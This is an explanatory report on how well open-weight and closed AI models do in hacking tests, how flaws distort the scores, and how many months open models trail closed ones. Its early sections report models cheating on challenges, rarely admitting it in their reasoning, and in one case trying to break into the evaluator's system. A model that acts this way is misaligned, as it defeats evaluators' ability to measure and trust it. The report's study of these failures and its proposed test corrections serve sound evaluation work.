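The nine models that the study labels open-weight tried to cheat on about 27 percent of challenges without an instruction, and the 13 closed models on about 37 percent. This is weak evidence that open models cheat less, because the study counts every model from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai as open, including Alibaba's Qwen Max models, whose weights the company has usually kept private. The closed models also ranged from 13 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 65 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

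Subtracting the successes that involved cheating would make the scores too low. With no instruction against cheating, Opus 4.8 solved 19 challenges, 11 of them with some cheating. When told to solve them legitimately, it solved 20 and cheated on none of those, so it could evidently have solved most of the 11 without cheating. A model may also search for a solution, find nothing useful and then solve the challenge itself, which still counts as a success with cheating.

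Without an instruction, the models solved an average of 41.5 percent of the challenges, counting those solved by cheating. With either instruction, they solved about 35 percent honestly. Cheating therefore probably inflated the average score by 6 or 7 percentage points, rather than the 15 points obtained by subtraction. The effect on any one model is harder to judge because each model attempted each challenge once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two identical runs could differ by about four of the 23 challenges.

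The instructions reduced the number of challenges on which a model searched online for the answer from 161 in the first condition to 25 in the third, but the number on which it probed its own machine or the test's files rose from 15 to 20. An evaluator who relies on such instructions still has to check the records.

When CAISI searched its own past tests, it also found models looking up walkthroughs and answers. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models were from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1 percent. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, GPT-5.4's rate was 56.5 percent without an instruction and 8.7 percent with the strictest one. Cheating rates depend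 heavily on the test and its rules, so a rate from one test is a poor guide to the rate in another.

Asking the model whether it cheated is also unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore reviews the records by hand before it publishes scores. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

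Blocking the internet would prevent most cheating of this kind, but it would also remove a resource that real attackers have. AISI deliberately left internet access on in at least one of its tests for that reason. A real attacker can find published exploits online, but not the password to the freight company's server. Unpublished challenges let evaluators keep the internet on without giving away the answers.

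### Hints and missing defenders

Evaluators often give a model information about the flaw it is tested on. According to noze, the same model scored about five times as high on CyberGym with the most information as with the least. Both scores can be accurate, but the higher one is relevant to attacks on published flaws and the lower one to the search for unknown flaws.

The work left after a model crashes a program is also easy to underestimate. The CyberGym researchers had to check 759 crashes for unknown flaws and confirmed only nine, about one in 84. An attacker would have to do the same checking and then turn a confirmed flaw into an exploit.

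The lack of defenders is a bigger problem for tests on whole networks. Suppose each step of a 23-step attack has a 5 percent chance of alerting someone who then ends the attack. Only about 31 percent (0.95<sup>23</sup>) of the runs that would otherwise succeed would finish. A model that completes three runs in ten on an undefended network would complete about one in eleven on a defended one. An agent that tries many commands at each step would probably do even worse.

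This calculation could underestimate the models, because an agent told to avoid detection might take fewer risks, though it might also get stuck more often. Evaluators can't tell from the existing results. Scores on AISI's ranges are a reasonable guide to how an agent would do against a small company with nobody watching the network, but they give little indication of how it would do against a bank with a security team.

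### Scores that are too low

AISI believes that its untuned set-up underestimates open models only slightly, but other tests show that the set-up can make a large difference. In Tencent (2026), GLM-5.1 solved 84.0 percent of CyberGym tasks using Tencent's own system, in which one agent directs several others. Z.ai had reported 68.7 percent for the same model in Claude Code. Tencent's system raised GLM-5.1's score almost to the 84.5 percent that Z.ai later reported for GLM-5.3.

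Tencent was promoting its own system, but it reported and corrected an error that had favoured that system. Its agents had at first received feedback from the fixed version of each program, which revealed information about whether they had triggered the right flaw. Tencent replaced this feedback with a reviewer that compared the agent's work with the description of the flaw. The 84.0 percent score comes from the corrected test.

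A token limit can also lower the score of a model that writes a lot. With 2.5 million tokens, a model that uses 20,000 per command can run 125 commands, while one that uses 40,000 can run only 62. The second model may be just as skilled, and if its tokens cost half as much, an attacker would pay the same per command for either model.

This criticism doesn't seem to undermine AISI's main comparison, because raising the limit on AISI's short tasks did not change which closed models the open ones matched. GLM-5.2 also used relatively few tokens in the early steps of "The Last Ones", so wordiness is probably not why it stalled later.

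Attackers can also combine models. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* (Lebovic, 2026) tested open models on ten penetration-testing scenarios with limits of 5 million and 25 million tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM 5.1 on its own, but it approached the scenarios differently, and the two together found and exploited more vulnerabilities than either did alone. Evaluators miss this gain if they test one model at a time or allow only a few retries, though the limit on retries matters at least for an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target.

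Some errors make scores too low and others make them too high. These don't simply cancel out, because they undermine different claims. A developer who cites a low score as evidence that a model is safe to release has to show that better tools and more attempts wouldn't have raised it. Anyone who cites a high score as evidence of danger has to rule out that the model remembered the solutions, cheated or relied on hints.

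### Does a high score predict harm?

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's argument from early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert thought a leak would have led to more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. At the time of that argument, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed.

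A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed later that month, including flaws in GitLab, a platform for managing code. Some people called it "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" understated the turbulence for anyone who hadn't expected it. Lambert also pointed out that an exploit is only one step towards harm. To use the Firefox exploit that GLM-5.3 wrote for Epoch AI, a criminal would still have to set up a website and get Firefox users to visit it.

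Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had concluded in September that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", though they added that defenders could benefit from the model too. Their conclusion is consistent with Lambert's observation, because attackers can have a new capability for months before they visibly use it. Their evidence covers how well the model writes exploits and how easily people can bypass its safeguards. It doesn't show how many criminals will use the model or what they will gain.

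Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that the outcome depends on who adopts these capabilities, how, and how fast. Defenders outnumber attackers and can check their own software before releasing it. A skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants, so it has less reason to change its methods. Saxe also notes that AI has been able to help attackers deceive people for years but has not revolutionised their work.

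Yet Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects privately run agents to change criminals' work considerably. Most criminal groups aren't held back by any single task, but an agent could help with many of their tasks at once. Both positions could be right if criminals adopt agents slowly at first.

A quiet first month could mean that the model was harmless or that attackers were only starting to use it. Suppose there are normally 20 serious intrusions a month and GLM-5.3 adds six. Chance alone would often change the monthly total by four or five, so one month's count couldn't reliably reveal the increase. After six months, the expected total would be 156 instead of 120, a difference large enough to stand out. Even then, investigators might not know whether GLM-5.3 caused the increase, because attackers can run it without leaving records with any provider and closed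 models were improving at the same time.

A tenfold increase in attacks would have been obvious within weeks, so the quiet first month is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, though not against a slower rise. Black October doesn't settle whether attacks rose, because disclosures count flaws that people found and reported, not attacks, and defenders using closed models may have found many of them. Fixing those flaws will eventually make software safer, but they remain one-day vulnerabilities until users install the fixes.

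Resolving this dispute would take months of attack counts, along with evidence from investigations about which models the attackers used. Better test scores would not resolve it, because no test measures how many attackers adopt a model, whether they can make money with it or how quickly defenders respond.

### Correcting the tests

| Flaw | Effect on the score | Design that would correct it |
|---|---|---|
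| The model remembers the code or the solution | Too high | Use private programs or ones written after the model's training, and check the records for recalled code |
| The model looks up the answer or finds it in the test system | Too high | Use unpublished challenges, keep the flag out of the agent's reach, and check the records of successful runs |
| The evaluators provide hints | Too high for attackers without that information | Report scores with and without the hints |
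| Nobody defends the network | Too high for monitored networks | Add security staff who can respond, and count only attacks that finish before they do |
| The token limit is short | Too low, especially for wordy models | Raise the limit until scores stop rising, and also compare models at equal cost |
| The tools or settings don't suit the model | Too low | Try several set-ups and look for technical faults in failed runs |
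| The model gets few retries | Too low for targets that an attacker can copy | Report success rates for several numbers of attempts |
| The evaluators test each model alone | Too low for attackers who combine models | Test combinations of models under the same total budget |

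## How far behind closed models are open models, and is the gap closing?

Many errors in test scores affect open and closed models alike, so comparing two models on the same test is often more reliable than interpreting either score alone. Researchers use these comparisons to estimate the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs equally well. For hacking, AISI estimated a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. The lag has probably changed little since then, but open models have become much more capable because the closed models they trail improved quickly in early 2026.

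### Working out a lag

Researchers measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that did at least as well as the open one on the same test and counting the months between the two releases. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, from February, a lag that Clark puts at 4.3 months in *Import AI 465*. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI based its estimate of 4 to 7 months on these two results.

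AISI's estimate fits the best open model of the time better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the comparison. On the short tasks, AISI matched V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark places it somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On the range, it fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model that was seven months older, so its lag there was more than seven months.

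### Putting many tests on one scale

CAISI pools the results of many tests into a single rating for each model. On its scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. The formula is similar to the one behind its estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's CTF score, with the model's rating *R* and the task's difficulty *D* in different units:

$$P(\text{solved}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R-D)/400}}$$

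If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 4), a model rated 400 points higher has a 71 percent chance (odds of 10 to 4). On a task that the first model has a 1 percent chance of solving, the higher-rated model has only about a 9 percent chance.

A gap in ratings can also be converted into months. If an open model is 300 points below the best closed model, and the best closed rating has been rising by 60 points a month, the lag is five months.

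CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. Across all subjects, including mathematics, science and software engineering, it was closer to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind closed models in hacking and six months behind overall.

UK AISI and CAISI had to base Kimi K3's pooled rating on ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone, while the other models' ratings covered more kinds of hacking. If Kimi K3 was unusually weak at writing exploits, its rating understated its general hacking ability.

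Epoch AI's Cyber ECI is a similar index for hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models of October scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates from these scores that open models lag by six to seven months.

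### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates of the gap use different tests. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates models by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete, measured by how long human experts need. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Epoch AI and Raschka, 2026) compares models' general ability.

| Open model | Estimate from | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released January to September 2025 | AISI | Hacking | 6–10 months |
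| GLM-5 | *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All subjects | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Faisal, from AISI's tests | Hacking | About 4.5 months |
| Best open models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | All subjects | 4 months on average |
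| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | All subjects | 93 days |

Barry's estimate of six to seven months looks high mainly because it counts back from October, when Epoch AI published it, rather than from August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. That model came only four to five months after the closed models on either side of it in the index. A lag counted Barry's way grows by a month every month until a better open model comes out, and then drops. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after Barry's estimate appeared. AISI's method is more useful for predicting when an open equivalent of a new closed model will arrive, while Barry's shows how far behind the best open model is on a particular day.

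The release date of an open model can be ambiguous. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own service on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). The later date matters more for misuse because the developer keeps control of the model until the weights are public. Using that date would increase Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind Mythos 5 from about four and a half months to almost five.

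Giving models different amounts of computing can distort the comparison more. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours half the time. When the researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens, that rose to 10.5 hours. The study found that the length of task the best models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, the extra tokens and second chance were equivalent to about ten months of progress, more than most of the lags in the table. Giving the closed model a much larger budget could easily double the apparent lag.

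The lag also depends on the subject, but estimates are inconsistent about whether open models are further behind in hacking than in other subjects. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the best closed models in hacking than overall. Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than overall, although its general figure is an average over several months and its hacking figure is from a single date. Epoch AI's estimates also vary among subjects unrelated to security. Its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly.

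### Has the lag shrunk?

AISI's estimates suggest that the gap shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. This is plausible but hard to check, because the 2025 tests were internal and the estimated ranges for the two dates overlap. CAISI's results offer some support. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored below Opus 4 on both of CAISI's hacking benchmarks, although Opus 4 was more than five months older. But gpt-oss had already beaten Opus 4 on one of those benchmarks less than three months after Opus 4 came out, so the lag in 2025 depended heavily on the model and the test.

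In December 2026, AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held", and this cautious judgement seems right. On ranges alone, the gap appears to have narrowed from almost seven months for GLM-5.2 to about four and a half for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but AISI used different ranges in December, with few runs on each, and did not test exploit writing.

In exploit writing, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview only a month after the release of Kimi K3, which had done poorly at it. The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's poor results might be explained by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a training set built from Claude's answers would contain little of that material, even if it taught Kimi K3 to do well on ordinary benchmarks. Open developers who depended on such answers might stay far behind in exploit writing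 for a long time. But GLM-5.3's result followed Z.ai's own security training, so a developer can evidently make up for the missing answers.

### A constant lag can still mean rapid progress

Suppose the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every *d* months, and open models are always *L* months behind. If closed models can complete tasks of *H* hours, open models can complete tasks of

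$$H_{\text{open}} = H \times 2^{-L/d}$$

If open models stay 5.7 months behind closed models, as GLM-5 was, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 5.7 months, open models will always manage tasks half as long as closed models can. When the best closed models can complete 3.2-hour tasks, open models can complete 1.6-hour tasks. A year later, closed models would be at almost 14 hours and open models at almost 7. Both the open models' task length and the difference in hours would have grown more than fourfold, while the lag stayed the same.

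A model can be far behind in score but only a few months behind in time. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on exploit writing, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for leading US models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). But it finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

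In July, AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By October, open models had largely repeated those jumps. The table shows how much open models' abilities have changed since 2023.

| Open model | Released | What it could do in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Exploited no flaws in two early experiments with agents |
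| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Solved three of 40 professional hacking challenges |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Exploited about a quarter of a set of known flaws in web applications |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Exploited about half of those flaws |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Completed about a third of a 32-step network attack on average |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Finished that attack in one of ten runs |
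| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Turned published fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Finished an attack on a network with antivirus software in three of ten runs |

The tests and agent programs changed along the way, so the table can't give a rate of progress.

### What the months are worth to defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers can run an equally capable model without safeguards. Anthropic tried to provide this head start with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview.

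Defenders need that time to fix flaws and install updates as well as to find the flaws. Suppose they take six weeks to find a flaw with a new closed model, the software's developer takes eight weeks to fix it, and customers take another six to install the update. If an equivalent open model appears seven months after the closed one, the last customers will have updated about ten weeks earlier, but if the lag is four and a half months, the open model will arrive just before they finish updating.

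The fixes also create a risk, as Ament and colleagues showed with the patch gap in Firefox. A long head start doesn't help a company that installs updates late. The freight company also can't fix its suppliers' software, so it benefits from the head start only if the suppliers use that time to fix it.

Defenders may get extra time because attackers don't all adopt the best open model at once. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads a month after its release as DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage. But a single capable group can cause serious harm, and nobody knows how long such a delay would last.

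Defenders can also use the lag to make rough forecasts. Faisal reports that AISI expects open models to gain the abilities of late 2026's best closed models during 2027. GPT-6 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest network, was already available in October 2026. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open model of similar ability should appear by about May 2027.
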